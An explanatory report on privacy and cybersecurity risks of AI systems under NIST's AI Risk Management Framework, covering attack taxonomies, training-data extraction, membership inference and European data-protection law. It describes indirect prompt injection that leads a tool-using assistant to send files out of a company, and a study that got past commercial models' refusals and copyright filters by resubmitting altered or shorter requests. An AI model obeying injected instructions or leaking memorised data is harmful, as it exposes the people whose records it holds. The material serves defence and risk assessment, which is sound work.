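# Privacy and cybersecurity risks of AI systems under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

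## Where NIST's framework lists privacy and security risks

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence for organisations that build or use it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published version 1.0 in January 2023. Congress had ordered the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is voluntary, although regulators and legislators have since based rules on it. While NIST was still drafting it, Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, wrote that such guidance could set de facto standards without being a mandate.

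NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system as any engineered or machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This definition includes both spam filters and chatbots. The framework defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Two are "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced", and the others cover validity, safety, accountability, explainability and fairness. Because privacy and security are only two of the seven, they take up a few of the document's 42 pages, in four separate places that are not quite consistent with one another.

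### What an attacker can reach in an AI service

Security engineers judge a computer system by its confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the system) and availability (the system keeps working). An AI service can lose these properties at points that ordinary software does not have. In a hypothetical example, a health insurer licenses a language model for an assistant that answers its staff's questions about claims. The company that built the model is the developer, and the insurer that puts it to use is the deployer.

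The developer begins by collecting text, much of it from the open web. An attacker can add text to the training data without access to the developer's computers, by publishing a page that the developer later collects. Planted text can change how the finished model behaves, which is called data poisoning. The training data also includes personal information from the collected pages. If the insurer then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a smaller collection of its own, its customers' claims letters become training data too.

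Training turns all this text into weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), points out that an attacker may target the training code as well as the data. The attacker can do this through third-party software libraries, which are often open source, or through the random number generator.

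The model's weights are stored in a file. A thief who copies the file has the model and what researchers call white-box access, the ability to see the weights. A supplier who alters the file before the insurer receives it can add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the supplier chose.

Most attackers never gain access to the file. They have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. In the insurer's service, the input is a prompt containing the insurer's standing instructions and whatever the employee types. Someone with a stolen login, or any customer if the insurer opens the assistant to the public, may be able to extract passages of the training data just by asking questions. They can also try to recover the standing instructions, or collect enough answers to build a copy of the model. Inputs that take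 an unusual amount of computation can slow the service for everyone else.

A model that finished training last year has no information about a claim that arrived this morning, so the insurer adds retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the insurer's files and adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. This allows people without a login to influence the model. If a claimant sends a letter containing instructions, the system may retrieve the letter and the model may follow them instead of the employee's, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Retrieval also increases what the assistant can leak, because records that were never in the training data now pass through the prompt.

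The risk increases further when the insurer gives the assistant tools to send email, browse the web or run commands. The assistant is then an agent, an AI system that takes actions toward a goal. A hidden instruction that could previously only distort an answer can now make the assistant send a file out of the company. The severity of the harm depends largely on which permissions the insurer gave the tools.

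Underneath lie servers, databases, chat logs and software packages. Attackers break into these by the same means as at any other company.

### Four passages in the AI RMF

Section 1.2.4 of NIST's framework, on fitting AI into an organisation's existing risk management, gives examples of "overlapping risks" that AI shares with other software. Apart from the energy use of heavy computing, these are risks to the privacy of people in the training data; a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability that affects the AI system, the data it learned from or the answers it gives; and weaknesses in the software and hardware underneath. For the insurer, these risks would concern the claims letters, the assistant and its answers, and the servers. NIST advises treating AI risks together with other critical risks such as cybersecurity and privacy, partly because this is more efficient.

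Section 3.3 covers security. A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. It is resilient if it withstands unexpected events or degrades safely when it cannot. The section lists the common concerns in one sentence: adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause model errors), data poisoning, and the theft of models, training data or other intellectual property through the system's endpoints (the interfaces where it answers queries). NIST does not explain these attacks here and refers the reader to its general cybersecurity guidance.

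The definition of a secure system does not fit that list well. Someone who poisons a web page gains no unauthorised access, and an employee who coaxes claims letters out of the assistant has a valid login. NIST partly addresses this by adding that resilience also covers "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". Even so, an organisation that reads "secure" as "no unauthorised person gets in" will miss much of what can go wrong.

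Section 3.6 covers privacy, which NIST defines broadly as the norms and practices that safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity, such as freedom from intrusion and control over what others learn about oneself. A person can lose privacy even if no stored record leaks, because an AI system may infer their identity or a private fact about them from data that looked harmless. NIST mentions privacy-enhancing technologies, de-identification (removing names and other identifying details) and aggregation as remedies. It warns that these techniques can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can affect fairness. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy in its circumstances.

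Appendix B, in contrast to section 1.2.4, emphasizes how AI's risks differ from those of traditional software. NIST's list of risks that are new or larger in AI includes the privacy risk from AI's greater ability to aggregate data, changes during training, deliberate or not, that "may fundamentally alter AI system performance", and the difficulty of testing AI systems or even deciding what to test. NIST also says that guidance predating the AI RMF cannot comprehensively address evasion (feeding a trained model altered inputs), model extraction (recovering a model or a working copy of it through its interface), membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the training data), attacks on availability, "or other machine learning attacks". Nor can that guidance account for the complex attack surface of AI systems (the points at which an attacker can try something) or the risks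 of building on other companies' models.

The framework does not clearly separate the risks AI shares with other software from those it does not. It lists availability both as an example of overlap (page 8) and as a gap in existing guidance (page 39). It also lists membership inference as a gap, although such an attack breaches the confidentiality of training data, which the framework counts as an overlapping concern. Before the framework existed, Stanford HAI had pointed out that NIST already had elaborate frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy, and that AI did not obviously pose fundamentally different risks.

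The two passages can both be right if we separate what an organisation needs to protect from how it can lose it. The insurer wants to keep its customers' letters secret, as it did before it used AI. It can encrypt the database, restrict access and pass every ordinary software audit, but the fine-tuned model may still repeat a letter to someone who asks the right question. Vassilev and colleagues make the same point about a much stronger precaution. Cryptographic methods can keep training data confidential throughout training, but people who query the finished model may still extract information about those data. The older controls are still necessary, because work on the model won't protect a database left open, but they are not enough. NIST never says this explicitly in the AI RMF, and a reader who stopped at section 1.2.4 could reasonably conclude that an existing security programme already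 covers AI.

Defenders of machine-learning systems also know less about how secure their systems are than designers of cryptography do, who can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on what some popular defences can achieve. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and new attacks may defeat them.

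### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The second half of the AI RMF divides risk management into four functions. Under each, NIST lists outcomes, which are short statements of what should be true in an organisation that manages its AI risks well. An organisation may choose among these outcomes, which are neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence.

Govern covers the organisation's policies, training and assignment of responsibility. The insurer would keep an inventory of its AI systems, make its executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and plan for the failure of a high-risk system bought from a third party. Under Map, the insurer would describe the particular system and its setting, including third-party components, and make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. It should record at this stage that its assistant reads letters from strangers. Measure means testing the system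 before deployment and regularly afterwards, preferably with people who did not build it. Under Manage, the organisation assigns money and staff to the risks identified under Map and Measure. It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, and it should have a way to switch off a system that does not work as intended and a process for informing people affected by an incident.

Two outcomes under Measure directly address security and privacy. Measure 2.7 reads "AI system security and resilience … are evaluated and documented", and Measure 2.10 reads "Privacy risk of the AI system … is examined and documented". The words omitted from both are "as identified in the MAP function", so these evaluations depend on which risks staff identified during Map. If the insurer's staff did not think of hostile letters then, nothing in Measure 2.7 will lead them to test for such letters.

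Neither outcome sets a level that a system must reach. Under Measure 2.6, by contrast, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, whereas it only evaluates security and examines privacy risk. On the wording alone, an insurer that tested its assistant, found that it repeated claims letters and recorded the finding would have achieved Measure 2.10. Acting on the finding falls under Manage, where NIST calls for a response to high-priority risks. Accepting the risk counts as a response, and NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. It does advise that systems that learn from sensitive data, such as personally identifiable information, may deserve higher priority from the start, and that development and deployment should stop if a risk is unacceptable, until the organisation can manage it.

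The listed outcomes are harder for a deployer to achieve than they look. NIST acknowledges that a developer may measure risk differently from the company that buys its model, or may not disclose how it measured risk. The insurer can query the model and inspect its own documents, but it probably cannot see the developer's training data. It is also unclear how much the framework helps, because NIST published version 1.0 without evidence that organisations that follow it have fewer failures, and left evaluating its effectiveness to future work.

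### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The AI RMF names its attacks in a handful of lines. The fuller vocabulary comes from Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue, which NIST published in March 2025 under the number AI 100-2, with contributors from Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and British governments' AI institutes. It is as voluntary as the AI RMF. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions:

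- the type of system, which is either predictive (a fraud detector that labels each claim as suspect or not) or generative (a model that writes text or makes images);
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place, chiefly training or deployment;
- the attacker's goals;
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over some training data, over the model, over the source code, or merely the ability to send queries;
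- the attacker's knowledge of the system.

The claimant's letter with hidden instructions is thus an attack on a generative system at deployment. If the attacker wants to extract other people's records, the goal is to compromise privacy. The attacker controls one document that the model may read and needs to know almost nothing about the model.

Attackers' goals follow the three properties of security, with confidentiality renamed privacy. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker, such as when a fraud detector passes a fraudulent claim. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which someone gets around a developer's restrictions on a model to use its abilities for harm. Misuse does not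 fit well under the three properties, because the attacker may be an ordinary user and the company that runs the model need not lose any data. One technique can serve several goals. For example, the catalogue's index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy.

The catalogue defines white-box attacks more strictly than everyday usage does. The attacker must know the training data and the model's design as well as its weights, and the term also covers attackers who know which defences are in place. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the interface that every user has. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the weights, or the weights but not the training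 data. A developer who publishes a model's weights for download gives everyone at least the second kind of gray-box access.

Vassilev and colleagues follow their field in using "privacy" for what other security specialists call confidentiality, which may cause confusion. They apply the term to a company's secrets as well as to people's. Their catalogue therefore classes model theft as a privacy attack, while section 3.3 of the AI RMF treats it as a security concern. Membership inference is also a privacy attack in the catalogue, but the framework's Appendix B lists it among security concerns. A company that gives Measure 2.7 to its security team and Measure 2.10 to its privacy team would do well to decide which team will test for membership inference.

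Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks on the platform that an AI system runs on, which they consider part of conventional cybersecurity, so their catalogue does not cover an unprotected database of chats. The AI RMF covers such a database under section 1.2.4, but version 1.0 does not mention prompt injection, which the catalogue does cover. The table lists the main risks with the passages that name them and a case that illustrates each.

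| Risk | Where NIST names it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction: recovering training passages by querying a model | AI RMF 3.3 | Training text recovered from language models |
| Membership inference: deciding whether a record was in the training data | AI RMF, Appendix B | VaultGemma, a language model whose training limits what it reveals about each record |
| Inference of identity or private facts | AI RMF 3.6 | Anonymous people identified from what they write online |
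| Data poisoning: altering training data to change a model's behaviour | AI RMF 3.3 | The experiment with 250 planted documents |
| Evasion: altering an input so that a model misreads it | AI RMF 3.3 and Appendix B | Altered traffic signs |
| Indirect prompt injection: placing instructions in content a model will read | AI 100-2 | The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Model extraction: recovering a model or a working copy through its interface | AI RMF 3.3 and Appendix B | Models copied through their public interfaces |
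| Weaknesses in data storage and ordinary software | AI RMF 1.2.4 | Stored chats at DeepSeek and Character.AI; the LiteLLM software package |

### The revision and the change of name

NIST is revising the AI RMF, according to a notice on the framework's website that gives no date or version number. The notice also cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The AI RMF's text on privacy and security mentions none of these subjects, so that instruction alone would leave it largely unchanged. NIST originally planned a formal review, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. A minor revision would be numbered 1.1, and only a major one would change the first digit. Meanwhile, NIST has set out its newer thinking on security in companion documents, including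 a Cyber AI Profile, a set of control overlays and a draft successor to the attack taxonomy. NIST (2026) released that draft in November, with a focus on agents.

Those newer documents refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), requires federal agencies to use this term instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to a note dated 20 October in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the overlays were renamed from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", but NIST did not change documents it had already issued.

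The new term does not change the technology. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities in the industry. In a NIST document, however, an "SI system" is any AI system, including the insurer's assistant. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), for instance, covers attacks on the AI that companies run today and harms from its misuse or malfunction. Existing legal definitions also remained unchanged, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey wrote in *AI by any other name?* the day after the signing. The president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

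In early December, Giella found that some federal agencies were still writing "AI". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which was given its current title in 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

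## Training text recovered from language models

Language models sometimes store passages of their training text in a form they can reproduce, which researchers call memorisation. Recovering these passages by querying the model is called training-data extraction. Unlike a leak of stored chats, it draws the text from the model's weights rather than from a database.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted passages of training text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The passages included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, some of which had appeared in only one training document. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The chatbot eventually produced training text instead, including real contact details. Later research has concentrated on published books, partly because authors are suing AI companies for copyright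 infringement. Books also make good test material because researchers can check the output against the original, which they can rarely do with personal contact details.

### Why training causes memorisation

Developers train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position in the training text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In most sentences, patterns learned from other sentences already make the right token likely. Those patterns help little with the digits of an insurance policy number, which the model can predict better only by storing them. Training reinforces whatever reduces the model's error, whether that is a general pattern or a stored number.

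Repeated text is easier to extract because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. A larger model can also store more detail without making its other predictions worse. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which extraction rose consistently with both repetition and model size.

A language model can memorise only a limited amount of data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so the models could only get better at predicting them by memorising them. As the data set grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is a single weight, and a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer). Doubling the numerical precision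 of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would have about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. That is too little to store most of the training data, but the model could still hold thousands of whole books. A novel of 270,000 characters, about the length of *The Great Gatsby*, would take up less than a ten-thousandth of the space even without compression.

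The exact figure is uncertain. Morris and colleagues list capacities only for models with at most about 7 million weights, so applying their result to commercial models is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits on a task with random labels. These experiments measured different things, but in each, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

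### The probability of recovering a passage

In the standard test for extraction, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time. Probabilistic extraction measures how often it succeeds. The probability of producing the whole 50-token passage in one attempt is

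p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where p₁ is the probability of the correct first token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the correct second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the tokens in a 50-token passage have a geometric mean probability of 0.98, one attempt recovers the passage with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Five attempts give the attacker just under a 90% chance of at least one success, and six give 93%. If the mean falls to 0.90, the chance per attempt falls to about 0.005, and the attacker needs 446 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Longer passages are also harder to recover, and at a mean of 0.98, a 100-token passage comes out in 13% of attempts.

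Anyone who has the weights can calculate p by running the model once over the passage. An attacker with only black-box access generally has to make the attempts. An attacker who doesn't already know the passage also has to work out which of the 446 answers is correct.

### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 14 models with published weights. They tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They drew half at random and chose the rest, which included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated p at every step. They counted a passage as extracted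 if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts, and measured how much of each book lay within extracted passages.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. Yet the extracted passages covered 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. About 43% of *Harry Potter* lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4% in every model. An average extraction rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk to any particular document.

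Size alone does not explain these differences. At a stricter threshold of 1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B but only 25% for the older Llama 1 65B, which is nearly as large. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about half of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised between 4% and 6%. Repetition in the training data accounts for some of the pattern. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not seen whole copyrighted books in training, reproduced a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were quotations that appear on many websites, including one from the King James Bible and one from a Barack Obama speech. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands why models memorise some training text and not the rest.

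How much text an attacker can extract also depends on how much of it they already have. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For *Harry Potter*, they needed almost no prompt. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", they had the model continue from its own output, using a search method that looks for the most probable continuation, and supplied a heading whenever it ended a chapter. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

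Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested whether a fluent model could produce the right words by luck, using books published after Llama was trained. In one of these books, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability below a trillionth of the researchers' threshold.

Shorter passages are weaker evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from after its training. When the target was ten tokens long, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages, compared with an estimated 1.8% for unseen text. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could have occurred because the text was predictable. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, so predictability could explain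 few of the extractions.

Their method also identifies text that a model has memorised but that no attacker could realistically extract. Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than could be explained by how it scores comparable prose it has not seen. The model would reproduce only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorised passages would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both memorised and feasible to extract. For an organisation assessing its exposure to attackers, the 12.3% figure is the mainly relevant one.

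### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, train it to refuse some requests and filter its output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested whether these safeguards prevent extraction of training text. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers submitted randomly altered versions of the request, up to 10,000 per book, until one worked. Once a model complied, they kept asking it for more without supplying any further text from the book.

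The researchers measured success as the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in order, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost is for the requests to continue.

| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
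| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and they could not get any model to start reproducing one romance novel, *The Duchess War*. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 4% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, whereas the longest string Nasr and colleagues had obtained from ChatGPT was slightly over 4,000 characters.

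Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, choosing those that recovered the most text, so the table does not rank the companies. They do not claim that any of the four is safer than another. They reported their findings to the companies in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The percentages do not apply to the newer models the four companies have released since.

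### How well the defences work

Before training, developers can use software to find repeated documents and long repeated strings and keep one copy of each, so that the model does not train on the same passage thousands of times. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often. This defence also protects models that anyone can download, because it changes what the weights contain. But it can miss text that recurs in varying forms, such as a novel that thousands of web pages quote piece by piece, and it does not protect passages that appear only once. Fine-tuning can bring the repetition back, because an organisation with a small data set often trains on it several times.

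Refusals and output filters leave the memorised text in the model and are meant to keep it from reaching the user. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's refusals were the most effective safeguard, and the researchers never got past the first chapter of any book with that model in the main experiments. But GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled the identical one, and the researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off Gemini's answers until the researchers changed how they made their requests. Asking the other models for shorter answers helped the researchers avoid the filters.

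Such safeguards are fragile because people can try repeatedly. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A company can reduce that chance by limiting how often a customer may try or by watching for thousands of nearly identical requests. Ahmed and colleagues often asked a model to continue hundreds of times without encountering any safeguard.

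Personal records are harder to filter than novels. A filter can compare output with a list of published books, but to recognise the hypothetical insurer's claims letters, it would need a copy of them, which would be another sensitive file to protect. It could instead block anything that looks like a phone number, but that would also block numbers the staff legitimately need. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) attempts to reduce memorisation in models that have already been trained.

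### Whether rare personal records are at risk

The web contains many copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*, while a claims letter may exist only once. The results for books may therefore reveal little about the risk to personal records, and the research partly supports this. Most of the 200 books yielded almost nothing, and nearly all personal records are more obscure than a published novel. An attacker also needs something to prompt with and may have no way to confirm that the output matches a private document.

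But a model can memorise text without much repetition. Some of the contact details in GPT-2 came from a single document. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that in fine-tuned models, like the insurer's, how often an item of personal data appeared in the fine-tuning data was a poor predictor of whether the model had memorised it. Extraction rates also differed between seven languages, even though the models had trained on the same data. Fine-tuning did not consistently increase the amount of personal data that the researchers could extract from models with 8 to 12 billion weights, which revealed more to begin with.

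Researchers can also overstate leaks of personal data. If a prompt contains someone's name and employer, a model may produce the correct email address just because companies form addresses in predictable ways. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a test that controls for such cues. The Wikipedia experiment is another reason for caution, since many personal details are no longer than ten tokens. A phone number is better evidence of memorization than an email address, because the surrounding text predicts few of its digits.

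The objection is correct that the 96% recovered from *Harry Potter* is not a rate at which models leak customer files, but the risk remains. The recovered books are evidence that a model can hold long texts almost word for word, and that the safeguards on leading commercial models in 2025 did not reliably prevent users from extracting them. A small leak can also do more harm when the text comes from customer files. Recovering 4% of a novel, about 3,200 words, is no substitute for buying it, but the same number of words could amount to several complete claims letters, and one letter is enough to expose a customer.

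The insurer can measure its own exposure by adapting the comparison that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used. It would prompt the fine-tuned model with the openings of letters from the training set and of similar letters it had held back, then compare the probabilities the model gives to the correct continuations. Markedly higher probabilities for the training letters would indicate memorisation. Even if the insurer found no difference, a longer or better prompt might still extract training text. Firmer assurance for rare records would have to come from the training method, such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the trained model.

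### When European regulators treat a model as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people and does not apply to anonymous information. If someone can extract personal data from a model's weights, the model itself may fall under the law. In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous and that national authorities must decide case by case.

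A model designed to supply personal data about people in its training set can never be anonymous. The EDPB's examples include a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. Any other model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting training subjects' personal data from it and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use. Even if the weights contain no readable records, information can remain "absorbed" in them as mathematical relationships. A developer that claims anonymity must support the claim with documentation, for example of how it limited personal data in training and how well the model resists known attacks.

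This is a stricter standard than Measure 2.10 of NIST's framework, which sets no required level, but "insignificant" still has no numerical threshold. A phone number that comes out in one attempt out of three would surely fail the test, and one that needs 10²¹ attempts would presumably pass, but most cases will lie in between. Models with published weights should be less likely to pass, because outsiders can calculate the probabilities themselves and no company can refuse their requests or filter the output.

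If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, though it does apply to any personal data the operator later collects from users. If the model still contains personal data, a company should assess whether the developer trained it lawfully before deploying it. A European insurer therefore has a legal reason, which NIST's framework does not provide, to ask its supplier about training data.

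European guidance on anonymity is changing. The EU's Court of Justice considered when data count as personal in *EDPS v SRB*, which the Maltese regulator's notice *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) dates to 4 September 2025. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July 2026, follow that ruling. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that, under this approach, the same data set can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on who holds it and what they can realistically do with it. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, and the final version is to replace 2014 guidance that Opinion 28/2024 told authorities to use when judging models. Under the new approach, a model might be personal data for its developer, which can match the model's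 output to the original records, but anonymous for a customer that cannot. It is unclear how this would fit with the test in Opinion 28/2024, which also counts what other people could do.

On the same day, the EDPB also adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which address the problem before training begins. The draft suggests that developers define precisely what they collect and exclude websites that typically hold certain kinds of data. After collection, developers could filter out personal data, anonymise it or replace it with synthetic data.

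## Limiting what a model reveals about each record: VaultGemma

Membership inference means finding out whether a record was in a model's training data. It can succeed even when an attacker cannot recover the record itself, and it does harm when presence in the data set is sensitive. For example, if a hospital trains a model on the patient register of its HIV clinic, anyone who can tell that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour was a patient there.

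The attacker generally needs an exact or near copy of the record to run the test. Someone with an old letter to the hypothetical insurer already knows its contents. But if the insurer had fine-tuned its model only on claims it suspected of fraud, that person could also learn from the test that the insurer had suspected the claimant.

### How an attacker recognises a training record

The attack uses the model's loss on the record, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership. A low loss is weak evidence on its own, because almost any model will do well at predicting a letter full of stock phrases. The attacker therefore needs to know what loss to expect from a model that has never seen the letter.

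Strong attacks use reference models to judge whether a record was in the target model's training data. The attacker trains these models in the same way as the target, some on data that include the record and some on data that do not. Suppose the loss on a letter is about 2.7 in reference models trained on it and about 3.0 in the others. If the target's loss is 2.72, the letter was probably in its training data. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) scores each record by how much better the target's loss fits the losses of the models trained on the record than those of the other models.

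Training even one large language model is expensive, so most earlier researchers tried weaker attacks that did not use reference models. These attacks often did little better than guessing. Some researchers reported more success, but their non-members were texts from after the model's training, so an attack could succeed just by recognising newer text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacks or the models were responsible for the poor results. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on a collection of web pages. For each attack they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same pool of documents. The pools held up to 100 million documents, while earlier studies used fewer than 100,000.

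They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. When the models made one pass over the amount of data usually recommended for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition made the attack more successful. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data, but 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. An organisation like the insurer is therefore at greater risk, because it would probably fine-tune on a small data set several times. Fine-tuning reference models would also cost an attacker much less than training them from scratch.

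A few records can be exposed even when the average risk is low. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 documents that a membership inference attack scored highest had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the 713, since even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer that tests only for extraction could therefore miss a membership leak. However, many predictions changed with the random order of the training data, so an attacker with a single target model should not put much trust in any one prediction.

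### A mathematical limit on each record's influence

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure, which must involve some randomness. Let M be the procedure, let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of models that training could produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

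Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of data sets and every S. Since D and D′ can swap places, the limit applies in both directions. If ε (epsilon) is close to zero and δ (delta) is negligible, training produces nearly the same range of models with the record as without it. A larger ε allows a bigger difference.

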